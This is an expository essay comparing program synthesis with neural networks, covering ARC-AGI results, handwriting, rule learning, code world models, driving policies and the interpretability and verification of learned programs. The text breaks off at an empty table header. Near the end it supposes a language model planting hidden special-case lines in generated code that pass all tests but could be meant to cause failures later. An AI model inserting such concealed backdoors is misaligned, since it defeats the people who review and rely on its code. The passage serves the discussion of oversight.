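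OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games by itself and 95.35% with Schema. A combination of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 reached 98.98%. These figures slightly overstate the method's performance, because Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result.

Some of the gain may come from better memory instead of code. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning between moves and compress it when it gets too long. This tripled the score without requiring a program of the game. Tripling 13.33% would give 40%, so memory alone is unlikely to explain all of Schema's result, but measuring how much the program added would require a test that holds memory constant.

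The standard setup at ARC Prize lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. ARC Prize gives the cost of GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% in September, on this setup, as $26,000. Faisal reports these later scores for leading models, where an adapter is software from the model's developer that also preserves its reasoning between moves:

| Model | Standard setup | With the developer's adapter |
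|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Code can be useful here even when it doesn't model the whole game. Alexis Fox and co-authors, who won the 2026 paper prize, give a language model the full record of what it has seen and done, and let it search that record with code. Frieder's agents for the same games save confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files, and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. The system trains no weights on the test games, so whatever the agents learn about a game is in text or code that a person could read.

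### Who was vindicated?

Both sides of an old argument have cited such results as support. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who has long argued that neural networks need symbolic parts, pointed out in a July 2025 essay, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, that leading models do better when they can call a Python interpreter, which is a symbolic system. In his view, the companies that promised to reach general intelligence by enlarging networks have quietly adopted the hybrids that symbolic researchers recommended.

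Chollet has also long recommended program search guided by deep learning. When o3 did well on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, he described it as a form of this, in which the model searches through "programs" written in natural language as it reasons. He was guessing about how o3 worked, since OpenAI hadn't published the model.

The opposing view draws on *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argues that methods that use growing computing power eventually beat those that build in human knowledge. He names search and learning as the two methods that scale, so a language model that learns to write code and then tries thousands of programs fits his account as well as Marcus's.

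Marcus is right about most recent systems if "neurosymbolic" includes any network that writes and runs code. But symbolic researchers used to make a stronger claim, that designers should supply the right symbols and operations, and the evidence since 2024 goes largely against it. Ordinary Python did better than a purpose-built DSL in *The Price of an Explanation*. Tufa Labs found that hand-crafted tools hurt the results of its ARC-AGI-3 agent, which also writes code. ARC Prize reports that the team credits its gains to better base models and to models that process images as well as text.

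The results also count against the idea that larger networks are enough by themselves. Nguyen and Trinh cite ARC Prize measurements in which Qwen3.8-27B scores 1.5% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks when it answers without reasoning first, 22.8% with a little reasoning and 42.4% with a lot. The weights are the same in all three cases, so the network needs a long computation on each puzzle to use what it learned in training.

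Whether that computation is symbolic depends on what counts as a program. Chollet applies the word to reasoning in English, which is defensible because the text can contain a rule and its step-by-step application. But an English rule has no interpreter that gives the same result every time, and exact execution was one of the main reasons to expect programs to generalise. If any chain of reasoning is a program, the claim that program search won is almost impossible to refute.

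The more useful question is how much executable code adds to reasoning in words. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 25 fewer puzzles when it had to answer in code, yet code also solved a few that direct answers missed, and it gave Qwen3.8-27B a reliable second answer. This suggests that code currently works better as an optional tool than as a required answer format. A good test would be to give Frieder's agents the same puzzles and computing budget but no interpreter, so that they had to check their rules in words alone. A small drop from 87% would favour those who credit the network, while a fall to the level of the purely neural entries would be strong evidence for Marcus's view.

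## Does the advantage hold outside puzzles?

Puzzle designers make sure that a simple rule exists. Handwriting, physical measurements and driving may not have one, so they are harder tests of the idea that program synthesis needs fewer examples than deep learning.

### Handwritten characters

In 2015, Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum released Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. With it they published Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), a system that represents each character as a program for drawing it. The program specifies how many strokes the pen makes, which simple movements make up each stroke, and where each stroke starts relative to earlier ones. It also includes random variation, so each run draws the character slightly differently.

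Given one image, BPL searches for drawing programs that could have produced it and ranks them by Bayes' rule. BPL learns from other alphabets which movements are common and how strokes usually join, and uses this as its prior. To judge whether a second image shows the same character, BPL estimates how likely the same program is to produce it. Running the program again draws a new example, as *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) explains.

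The main test gives the learner one image of an unfamiliar character and asks it to find the same character among 20 from the same alphabet. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), in *The Omniglot challenge*, list these error rates:

| | After training on 30 alphabets | After training on 5 alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% | About 4.2% |
| Simple image network (2015) | 13.5% | 23.2% |
| Prototypical network (2017) | 13.7% | 30.1% |

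People got at most 4.5% wrong, and might have done better if they had taken more time or been rewarded for accuracy. The prototypical network is a meta-learner, so it needs many alphabets to train on, while BPL does almost as well with only five.

Networks closed the gap on this test by training on more data. When the researchers added rotated characters as new characters, the prototypical network's error fell to 6.0%. Another network, which also trained on stretched and shifted images, had an error of 1.5%, lower than both BPL and people. BPL kept its lead for years over networks trained without such additions, according to *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021).

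Omniglot has four other tasks: working out the strokes behind an image, drawing new examples of a character, inventing characters that suit an alphabet, and inventing characters from scratch. Judges trying to tell BPL's new examples from people's were right 52% of the time, about the level of guessing, and 49% of the time for characters invented to suit an alphabet. By 2019 no later system had attempted all five tasks, and the examples that networks drew often varied too much or too little. Lake and colleagues doubted that these drawings would pass as human, but nobody had tested this.

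BPL's designers built in the idea that characters consist of pen strokes and trained it on recordings of people drawing, whereas the networks trained only on finished images. The comparison therefore measures the effect of this extra knowledge as much as the effect of using programs. Lake and colleagues accept that the built-in assumptions are controversial, but reply that people don't learn characters from scratch either. They also re-released the recordings in a simpler format so that others could train networks on them.

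### Rules that people learn

Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues (2024), in *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans*, gave people and six computer systems 100 rules for turning one list of numbers into another. In each of 11 trials per rule, the learner gets an input, predicts the output and then gets the right answer. These are an easy rule and a hard one:

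```
easy    1 3 9 7              →   1 1 3 3 9 9 7 7
hard    7 9 0 2 6 8 3 4 6    →   0 9 7 4 6 3
```

The easy rule repeats every number, and nearly everyone learned it within three examples. The hard rule returns the third, second and first numbers, then always a 4, then the fifth and seventh. About half of the participants never learned it. Across all the rules, people predicted 52% of outputs correctly, a good result given that guessing would almost never work. Programming experience made little difference. People with none averaged 49%, and those with substantial experience averaged 53%.

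The researchers' own system, MPL, searches for a series of editing steps that turn the examples themselves into a program. For the easy rule, it stores the example and then splits off the first number on each side:

```
F(1 3 9 7)  =  1 1, followed by F(3 9 7)
F(3 9 7)    =  3 3, followed by F(9 7)
```

Another step lines up these equations and puts a variable wherever they differ, which gives "x x, followed by F(the rest)". MPL needs little search here because the examples already contain the repetition.

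With 500,000 search steps per trial, MPL matched people, and so did Fleet, which searches by making small random changes to programs. RobustFill and two exhaustive searches did no better than people at the 25th percentile. Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, learned about as many rules as a person at that level. With 5,000 steps, Fleet did much worse, while MPL still learned rules at no less than 84% of its earlier rate. MPL stayed within the human range even with 50 steps per trial, which is about how many ideas a person could consider in half a minute at one or two a second.

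All six systems write programs, so the study compares ways of finding a program and doesn't test whether direct prediction would fit people's behaviour better. Most of the rules also suited MPL, because Rule and colleagues chose them to involve the kinds of reasoning that its editing steps provide. MPL got every trial wrong on 12 rules, and for 11 of these it had no suitable step. They included adding up a list, reversing it and finding its largest number, which people usually got right.

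People's results on ARC fit a strict program search less well. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,729 people on the 800 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and 790 of the tasks were each solved by at least one person. A second attempt raised the average score on the evaluation tasks from 47.8% to 60.2%, so people often recovered from a wrong first idea after learning only that it was wrong. About 9% of their wrong answers were copies of a grid already in the puzzle. No sensible rule would produce these copies, but some of the paid online workers may have just wanted to move on. *A Neurosymbolic Model of Human Reasoning on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (LeGris, Lake and Gureckis, 2025) proposes that people mix exact operations with approximate pattern completion.

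A network can also match people without learning as they do. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* confirms an earlier finding that people have more trouble with shapes that take a longer program to describe. Only networks trained on the largest datasets, with well over a billion images, predicted this difficulty better than program length did. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models now approach and sometimes exceed human accuracy on ConceptARC puzzles given as text, but warns against treating such a score as proof of the underlying ability.

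### Equations from a few measurements

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a set of measurements. A typical method runs an evolutionary search over formulas, adjusts their constants to fit the data, and penalizes each formula for its length. Researchers hope the formula will also hold outside the range of the measurements, where neural networks are often unreliable.

Suppose someone measures how far an object falls in one, two and three seconds, and wants to predict the distance after ten. The formula 4.9 × t² fits the first three distances, and so could a network. Many common networks continue in a straight line beyond their data, so they go badly wrong if the formula is right:

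| Seconds | Formula | Network | Skydiver with air resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 m | 4.9 m | 4.9 m |
| 2 | 19.6 m | 19.6 m | 19.2 m |
| 3 | 44.1 m | 44.1 m | 42.1 m |
| 10 | 490 m | 216 m | 342 m |

The last column assumes a top speed of 54 metres per second. In the first three seconds, air resistance changes the distance so little that rough measurements could miss it. After ten seconds the formula is off by 148 metres, and the network happens to be closer. A formula extrapolates well only if it describes the process outside the measured range, which a good fit inside the range doesn't guarantee.

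Chaudhuri gives several examples of success. DreamCoder built vector operations such as the dot product from data simulated with physics equations, then reused them in later formulas. Miles Cranmer and colleagues applied symbolic regression to dark matter. LaSR combines an evolutionary search with a language model, which forms general concepts from promising formulas and uses those concepts to suggest new formulas. LaSR found a new scaling law for language models, a formula for how their performance changes with quantities such as size. These examples show that the approach can produce useful formulas, but not how often it would beat a network given the same measurements.

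Language models may recall a law instead of inferring it from the data. If a table's columns are labeled "mass", "distance" and "force", a model can write down Newton's law of gravity without using the numbers. A careful test would remove the labels, rearrange known laws or add invented terms, and then check predictions outside the measured range. A new law such as LaSR's is better evidence of inference than a famous one, though the training data may still have included laws of the same general form.

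A system without a language model avoids this problem. Case and Danger extended AlexNot to differential equations, which describe how quantities change over time. The extended system rediscovered equations from physics, the life sciences and business using sparse, noisy data. But its designers knew what kinds of equation to expect, so these rediscoveries are weaker evidence than finding an unknown law would be.

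### Game worlds written as code

A world model predicts what will happen next. A learner can use one written as code to plan, as Schema does in ARC-AGI-3. The usual alternative is deep reinforcement learning, which trains a network by trial and error to earn rewards and often needs millions of moves.

In *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, Tang, Key and Ellis (2024) had GPT-4 write the world model in Python. Their system, WorldCoder, makes some random moves and records the results. GPT-4 then writes a function that takes the current state and a move and returns the next state and the reward. A refinement loop corrects the function until it fits every recorded move, and a separate planner uses the finished function to choose moves.

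WorldCoder also requires the code to include some way of earning a reward, even before it has found one. If the goal is to open a door with a key, the code might predict a reward for touching the key. That guess may be wrong, but testing it brings the player closer to the door. Tang and colleagues proved a limit on the number of moves this takes:

```
moves needed  ≤  D × (K + 1)
```

D is the largest number of moves needed to get from any state to any other by the shortest route. K is the size of the largest set of observations in which none follows from the rest, given the programs under consideration. Each plan takes at most D moves, and at most K plans can fail, because each failure reveals something new about the game. If D is 20 and K is 10, the limit is 220 moves, enough for ten failed plans and one successful plan of 20 moves each. The proof assumes that the planner is perfect, the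 game has no randomness, and the correct program is among those under consideration.

In Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes onto targets, WorldCoder learned the rules in its first 50 moves. Deep reinforcement learning took more than a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. GPT-4 almost certainly knew Sokoban already, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge, so WorldCoder didn't learn the game from 50 moves alone. But prior knowledge can't explain the whole result, because a language model with the same knowledge solved only 15% of basic levels when it chose each move directly. WorldCoder also learned a new version with teleporters that stop working when a box blocks them.

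A single program becomes unwieldy in a more complicated game. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, therefore had a language model write hundreds of small rules, such as "a player who touches a skull dies". Each rule *i* gives a probability *pᵢ* for each possible next value of an object's position or speed, and has a weight *wᵢ*:

```
probability of a value  ∝  p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂ × p₃^w₃ × ...
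```

Suppose one rule, with weight 1, gives an 80% chance that the player moves left and a 20% chance that it stands still. Another, with weight 0.5, gives a 40% chance of moving left and 60% of standing still. Together they give about a 77% chance of moving left. The system adjusts the weights to fit what happened in the game and deletes rules whose weights become very small, so one bad rule doesn't ruin the model.

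PoE-World started with less than a minute of recorded play from each of two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, then took at most 3,000 steps of its own. The researchers also tested it on altered versions of the games for which it had no recording. In the table, PPO is a standard method of deep reinforcement learning. The Pong score is the player's points minus the opponents', and 100 points in Montezuma's Revenge means collecting a key.

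| | Pong | Pong with three balls | Montezuma's Revenge | Same game, new layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |

PoE-World was the best of these with little experience, but it lost badly at Pong, and PPO overtook it there after about a million steps. The scores of 100 are also less reliable than they look, since the planner succeeded in only five of nine tries on the original Montezuma's Revenge and four of nine on the new layout. PoE-World also relied on software that turns each frame into a list of objects, rather than learning from pixels. The researchers had to repair that software by hand for each game, which kept them from testing more games.

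### Does the world model have to be code?

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) points out that code makes the same prediction every time and that people can inspect and replay it. A capable language model might do as well with notes in English. The ARC-AGI-3 results for Schema can't settle whether it would, because the gain might have come from better memory.

Sergey Rodionov has since separated some of these effects. His first agent, which Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, describes, kept a Python model of each game, simplified it, checked it against past observations and planned with it. Using GPT-5.5, it completed 15 of the 25 public games and had an average score of 58.12%. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, then compared four simpler agents. All of them could save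 files and run Python, but they had different instructions:

- describe the game in text;
- also keep a working program of it;
- also simplify the program from time to time;
- also make the program reproduce every recorded observation exactly, with tools for checking this.

The fourth agent scored highest with both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, at two levels of reasoning effort each. Its lead was sometimes narrow, and it used much more computing. With GPT-5.5, the text agent beat the second agent at both levels, so having to keep a program lowered scores when that was the only requirement added. A better model or more reasoning often mattered more than the choice of agent.

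With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the text agent completed every public level in 41% fewer moves than the human baseline. The fourth agent still scored slightly higher and also completed every level at a lower effort setting. The games were public before this model came out, so it may have trained on material about them. Still, the results suggest that checking predictions matters more than writing them as code, and that a strong enough model does not need a permanent program. Each agent ran only once per game in each setting, so the small differences are uncertain.

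### Driving on unfamiliar tracks

In control problems, the learned program is a policy, which chooses an action for each situation. PROPEL's programs for TORCS, a car-racing simulator, combine simple conditions with PID controllers. A PID controller corrects an error according to its current size, its accumulated past and how fast it is changing. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, give one program for the accelerator, which in outline is:

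```
if the car is very close to the centre line:  aim for engine speed 0.45
otherwise:                                    aim for engine speed 0.39
```

During training, PROPEL adds a network's output to the program's, improves the network, and then searches for a new program that imitates the combination. The final policy is the program alone.

Verma and colleagues trained policies on each of five tracks and tested them on the other four, for 20 combinations. With 25 training runs for each track, most programs completed a lap in ten combinations, while most neural policies did so in only two. In those two, the networks were faster, with laps of 92 seconds against the programs' 102, and 91 against 201. The programs also started with an advantage, because PROPEL began with a slow, hand-written controller that never crashed on any of the five tracks. When PROPEL started from a trained network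 instead, it failed on several tracks.

### Were the comparisons fair?

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs coped with new tracks because they drove slowly. To test this, they retrained the networks with a more cautious reward:

```
reward  =  β × forward speed  −  sideways speed  −  speed × distance from the centre line
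```

The original experiments used β = 1. Lowering it to 0.5 reduced the reward for speed, and the network's lap time on one training track rose from 54 to 77 seconds, compared with 61 seconds for the program from NDPS, PROPEL's predecessor. Of the 13 networks trained with β = 0.5 that learned this track, ten could also drive one unfamiliar track and nine could drive another, whereas the original networks had all crashed on both. Four networks learned a harder track, and all four could drive two new ones.

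This is good evidence that speed caused many of the crashes. It doesn't show that networks are equally reliable, because 17 of the 30 networks never learned the first track. Only a third of all training runs produced a policy that could drive the easier of the new tracks.

The second comparison uses Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid. Policies train on grids of 8 by 8 or 12 by 12 cells and then have to work on grids of 100 by 100. Programs written by a system called LEAPS use only the cells around the robot, but one of the networks in the original study received the whole grid. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simpler network the same local view as the program, plus the robot's last action. These are the average scores on the large grids, where 1 is perfect:

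| Task | LEAPS program | Network with the whole grid | Simple network with a local view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb stairs | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Leave a maze | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Top off markers | 0.21 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Visit four corners | 0.45 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Harvest markers | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

A policy with a local view can leave a maze of any size by following the wall on its right. The original network had to learn from a picture of the whole maze, which looks very different when the maze is larger. Much of the program's apparent advantage therefore came from its inputs, which a network can also be given. Someone still has to choose those inputs, and designing a DSL is one way to do so.

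The third task, getting out of a tight parking space, had no clear winner. Two of 30 programs solved all 100 test positions and none of 15 networks did, but on average the networks solved 18% of the positions and the programs 16%. The programs lost less accuracy between training and testing, mainly because they had solved only 26% of the training positions, compared with 86% for the networks.

Rajabpour and colleagues then designed a task that should suit programs, a maze with so few walls that wall-following no longer works. The policy has to keep a list of places it still needs to explore. A language model wrote Python programs in an evolutionary search, which found breadth-first search after 21 rounds. This standard algorithm explores all the nearest places before moving further out. It solved every test on 100 by 100 grids. A network with memory averaged 0.11, and did no better on the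 20 by 20 grids it had trained on.

This comparison is also unfair. Breadth-first search is standard in algorithms textbooks, so the language model had surely seen it before, and the algorithm jumps between distant places, which a robot in a maze can't do. The researchers also ran the program search only once. Still, the task shows how a program can use a list that grows with the maze, while the network has to fit everything into a fixed-size memory.

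### When to expect programs to win

The most useful sign that the advantage will hold is that the inputs already consist of meaningful parts, such as numbers in a list or objects with positions, and that a short, exact rule connects them. If software has to find those parts in images first, its mistakes limit what the program can do. It also helps if the learner can check a candidate rule against many recorded details. A few minutes of recorded gameplay, for example, can test thousands of small predictions.

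Programs have an advantage when data is scarce only if more data is hard to produce. Networks caught up on character recognition once researchers added rotated, stretched and shifted characters to the training data, and on Pong once they had trained for enough steps. Where more training data is easy to generate, a network may be the better choice, especially if speed or average performance matters more than following an exact rule.

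A network can cope with a larger grid than it was trained on if it needs only a local view, so much larger test inputs alone are not a strong reason to use a program. The case for a program is strongest when the task also requires a growing memory or an unknown number of repeated steps. By these criteria, a program suits planning routes through warehouses of any size from a database of shelf positions, while a network suits spotting damaged parcels in photographs when thousands of labelled examples are available.

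## Do people understand learned programs better?

A person may want to understand a learned model in order to predict its output for a new input, to find and fix a mistake in it, or to prove that it has some property for all inputs. A model can make one of these tasks easy and the others hard. *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (2026) defines a policy's interpretability as a person's ability to understand, explain and predict its behaviour, which leaves out repair and proof.

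### Prediction, repair and proof

All three are easy with the recolour-and-shift program, which turns every non-black cell green and then moves everything one cell to the right. A person can predict its output in a few seconds. For example, a row of 7 0 2 becomes 3 0 3 after recolouring and 0 3 0 after the shift.

Repairing a program is almost as quick. Suppose the synthesiser had returned the version that recolours only red, grey and blue cells. Someone who knows the intended rule could spot the list of colours and replace it with `non_black`. A network with the same fault has no line to edit, so its owner would probably have to retrain it on more examples, which might also change correct answers.

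Suppose a user needs proof that the output will always contain only black and green. After recolouring, every cell is black or green. The shift moves those cells and fills the left column with black, so no other colour can appear, whatever the size of the grid. Testing can't establish this, because there are far too many possible grids to try.

Attempting a proof can also expose a shortcut. For example, GridCoder 2 omitted the instructions that blacken the left column after a shift, and anyone trying to prove that the column always ends up black would have got stuck at the missing step. But a proof covers only the property that someone thought to state. The program that recolours just three colours is wrong even though it always leaves the left column black.

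### Readability that nobody tested

Researchers often treat the readability of programs as obvious. Rajabpour and colleagues call programmatic policies "intuitively" more interpretable than their networks, without testing this on people. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) describes a learned program that decides how to order jobs, and offers this line as an example of a readable rule:

```
if 1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0:  use MWR
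```

MWR gives priority to the job with the most work remaining. AO measures how many operations are available, and ST measures how much their durations vary. According to the paper, the program uses MWR when many operations are available and their durations are similar. That describes the tendency fairly, but predicting a particular decision takes arithmetic. For example, if AO is 0.5 and the three unexplained measurements are zero, the program uses MWR when ST is 0.8 but not when it is 0.9. The paper leaves studies with people to future work.

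*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) cites surveys arguing that every such claim needs a user study with a specific group of users and a specific definition of interpretability. It also cites Lipton's argument that a compact network can be easier to follow than a deep decision tree. Because user studies are expensive, the paper proposes measuring a policy's running time and memory use instead. These are easy to compare, but the scheduling rule would do well on both and still be awkward to read.

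### What students learned from a logic program

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, tested prediction on people, defining a program's comprehensibility as their average accuracy on new cases after briefly studying the program. The title comes from a standard the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed in 1988, that a learning system should teach people its result so well that they do better than people who study only the data.

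The researchers tested 43 cognitive science students who knew Prolog, a logic programming language, on the relation "grandparent", disguised as a fact about invented chemistry. A system called Metagol had learned four rules that define the relation. Before seeing these rules, 22 of the students tried to work them out from the examples, and only one succeeded. The other 21 then answered an average of 1.76 out of seven questions correctly, which rose to 5.24 after they read Metagol's rules.

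Practice explains little of this gain, because another 21 students who saw the rules straight away averaged 4.33. But the starting score is suspiciously low, since guessing on the five yes-or-no questions alone would give 2.5. Many students probably answered "don't know", so part of the gain may be greater willingness to answer. The study shows that a readable program can teach people a rule they couldn't find themselves. It had no group that learned from a network's predictions or from an explanation of a network, so it doesn't show that programs teach better than other kinds of explanation.

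In another experiment, 78 students read programs for four family relations. This one defines "grandparent", with a helper function for "parent":

```
p(X, Y)   if  p1(X, Z) and p1(Z, Y)
p1(X, Y)  if  father(X, Y)
p1(X, Y)  if  mother(X, Y)
```

Students who worked out what `p` meant answered an average of 6.56 of the seven questions correctly, while those who gave it a wrong name averaged 5.04. The gap was wider for "ancestor" (5.75 versus 3.08), whose definition refers to itself. Only 32 students named that program correctly, although its text is short. Stronger students may be better at both naming and answering. Asking students to name a program before answering didn't raise their scores.

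Helper functions such as `p1` didn't make programs easier to understand in general. The strongest evidence of a benefit was for "great-grandparent", where the helper reduces eight rules to three, but even that evidence was weak (p = 0.09). Library learning shortens programs by adding unnamed helpers like this one, so a shorter program isn't necessarily easier to read.

### Explanations that make people worse

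Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, found that a correct explanation can also do harm. They disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which players compete for territories and resources. A system called MIPlain learned rules for positions the player can win in one, two or three moves, and the researchers turned these rules into explanations with text and highlighted pictures. They recruited 90 people online, kept the 58 with middling scores on a first test, and split them at random into two groups. Both groups saw the correct moves for some practice positions, but only one saw the explanations.

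The explanations improved performance on two-move wins, lowered it on three-move wins, and made no difference to one-move wins. The two-move rule is to make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none, where a pair is two marks in a line whose third space is empty. The three-move rule is much longer. The player has to make a move that creates exactly one pair, consider the opponent's reply, and then apply the two-move rule to the resulting position.

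Ai and colleagues propose two conditions for an explanation to help, which they call a cognitive window. The rule must be short enough to learn. They model a person as searching through possible rules, whose number is:

```
m^n × p^((1 + j) × n)
```

Here *n* is the number of lines in the rule, *m* the number of templates for a line, *p* the number of basic operations, and *j* the largest number of conditions in a line. In this game *m* is 4, *p* is 2 and *j* is 2, so there are 32^*n* possible rules, or about a thousand for two lines, a million for four and 34 billion for seven. The researchers estimated from people's written descriptions of their strategies that online participants could manage two lines and university students four, both fewer than the seven lines in the three-move rule.

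Using the rule must also take less mental effort than solving the problem directly. The researchers estimate effort by counting the symbols a person has to process at each step. Counting pairs saves effort because people no longer have to look ahead through the opponent's replies. The one-move rule doesn't, because it is only an instruction to look for a winning move, which people would do anyway.

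This theory fits the results, but the researchers took the limits of two and four lines from the same experiments they used to support it. The samples were also small, and a version with university students ended up comparing two people with seven. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses showed no consistent effect, partly because many adults already played well. The finding of harm therefore needs to be replicated, but it is enough to cast doubt on the assumption that explanations can't do harm.

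Language models make explanations much easier to write, but not necessarily more useful. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) had language models explain learned logic programs for finding a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. Other language models rated explanations written this way above the hand-written kind used for the Island Game. Yet in a study of 144 people, those who read the language models' explanations did no better than those who learned from examples alone, either on circuits or on two related problems. Short explanations by experts didn't help overall either, though in an exploratory analysis they seemed to help people who had started well.

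### Finding mistakes in code

Repair has had less attention in these experiments, but a study of ordinary programming tests it. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) asked 35 students, academics and professional developers to write one short Java method themselves and another with a language model. For a third method, the participants only read the description. The researchers then planted errors in all three methods, and the participants had to find them without running the code.

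| Code | Planted errors found | Average time per error |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 37 seconds |
| Written with a language model | 80.0% | 60 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 109 seconds |

Using the model cut the average programming time from about 25 minutes to 15, but participants understood the generated code somewhat less well than code they wrote themselves. This difference was only just statistically significant. Participants also remembered their own code better, and ten of them said they had checked the generated code only superficially. One described the attitude as "tests pass, zap, done". The earlier studies that Oertel and colleagues review mostly agree. Shen and Tamkin, for example, found that developers who learned a new Python library with AI help scored lower on a later quiz, though a smaller study found no major difference.

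The bottom row is the most relevant, because someone who receives a program from a synthesiser has never seen it before. These participants spent about four minutes on a single method and missed a third of the errors. They also marked correct code as wrong more often than they did when checking code they had produced. A program of two hundred lines would presumably be much harder to check. The participants had a written description of what the code should do, whereas the user in a few-shot task may have only the examples and a rough idea of the rule.

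Even readable code can be hard to check when it fits the examples for the wrong reason. FlashFill's six-slash test for picture links was easy to read, but to see that it was wrong, a reader had to know that other picture pages might be stored in different folders. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* notes that people who can't program find it significantly harder to inspect code. For them, answering SmartLabel's questions about specific inputs is often easier than judging a whole program.

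### Names for learned functions

A library full of functions called `fn_42` and `fn_51` is hard to read even if every program in it is short. LILO uses a language model to name and describe each function, based on its code and examples of its use in solved tasks. The model works through the library in order, so that later names can build on earlier ones. For example, after naming one function `vowel_regex`, it could identify that `fn_51` replaces a consonant and call it `replace_consonant_with_substring`.

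Grand and colleagues measured how these names affected a language model's ability to solve new tasks with the library. The figures are averages over three runs, without the additional guided search that the full system uses:

| | No library | Numbered functions | Named functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text editing | 76.1% | 53.2% | 62.9% |
| Questions about scenes | 88.7% | 85.8% | 88.0% |
| Graphics | 32.1% | 21.0% | 21.0% |

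Replacing function numbers with names recovered less than half of the performance lost to numbering in text editing, most of it in questions about scenes, and none of it in graphics. Some of the graphics descriptions were wrong or unclear. One describes the sides of a shape as doubling in length when they stay the same, and the names of two functions that draw polygons describe their loops and turns but don't mention polygons.

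The experiment tested a language model's use of the names and didn't include human readers. Good names plausibly help people too, because students in Muggleton and colleagues' work did better when programs used familiar words such as "father" and "mother".

### Proving safety around a network

Proof is where programs have the clearest advantage, and it can work even when part of the system is unreadable. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, present REVEL, which trains a controller of this form:

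```
if every state the network's action could lead to is in the safe region:
    take the network's action
otherwise:
    take the safe rule's action
```

Suppose a robot is two metres from a ledge, and each movement may carry it up to half a metre too far. The safe region is everywhere before the ledge, and the safe rule is to back up one metre. If the network proposes moving forward one metre, the robot might move 1.5 metres, which is still safe, so the check passes. If the network proposes two metres, the robot might move 2.5 metres and fall, so the controller backs it up instead.

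To prove that the robot never falls, a verifier has to establish three facts about the safe region:

- it contains every starting position;
- it contains no dangerous position;
- from any position in it, the safe rule leads only to other positions in it.

The robot starts in the safe region. At each step, if the check passes, the network's action keeps the robot there, because that is what the check tests. If the check fails, the safe rule keeps it there. The robot therefore never leaves the region. This is true however the network chooses its actions, even if it chooses them at random.

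Analysing the network itself would be far harder. Anderson and colleagues tried leading verification tools of the time on their networks, and the tools failed to verify any of them within half an hour. REVEL only has to verify the safe rule, which consists of a few simple formulas for different regions. During training, it also makes this rule imitate the network as closely as it can while remaining provably safe, so the controller can become less cautious than it was at the start.

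The researchers tested REVEL on ten control problems. Two standard methods, an ordinary one and one designed for safe learning, each broke the safety rules during training on eight of the ten. REVEL's proof rules out such violations, and REVEL performed about as well as or better than the ordinary method on seven problems. Ensuring safety took extra computing time, though. On eight of the problems, REVEL spent an average of 87% of its training time finding new safe rules and proving them safe.

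The guarantee depends on a worst-case model of the environment, which the researchers wrote by hand for each problem. If the robot slides a full metre on a wet floor, the proof no longer applies. Anderson and colleagues warn that people who specify the environment or the danger wrongly may feel safer than they are. The proof also doesn't help anyone predict what the robot will do, since the network chooses most of its actions and even a robot that backed away from the ledge forever would count as safe.

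### Readable code from an opaque author

When FlashFill returns a program, anyone can find out why it preferred that program to others that fit, because Gulwani wrote down the ranking. A language model's preferences are spread over billions of weights. Suppose such a model solves the recolour-and-shift puzzle but puts two extra lines at the top:

```
if width(input) == 30:
    return input
```

The demonstrations are only three cells wide, so the program passes every test. A careful reader will find the extra lines and understand what they do, but won't know whether the model copied them from code it had partly memorized, guessed at a special case or added them to cause a failure later. Asking the model may help, but its answer comes from the same network and could be as wrong as LILO's description of the polygon.

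| Question about safety | Can a reader settle it from the code? |
|---|---|
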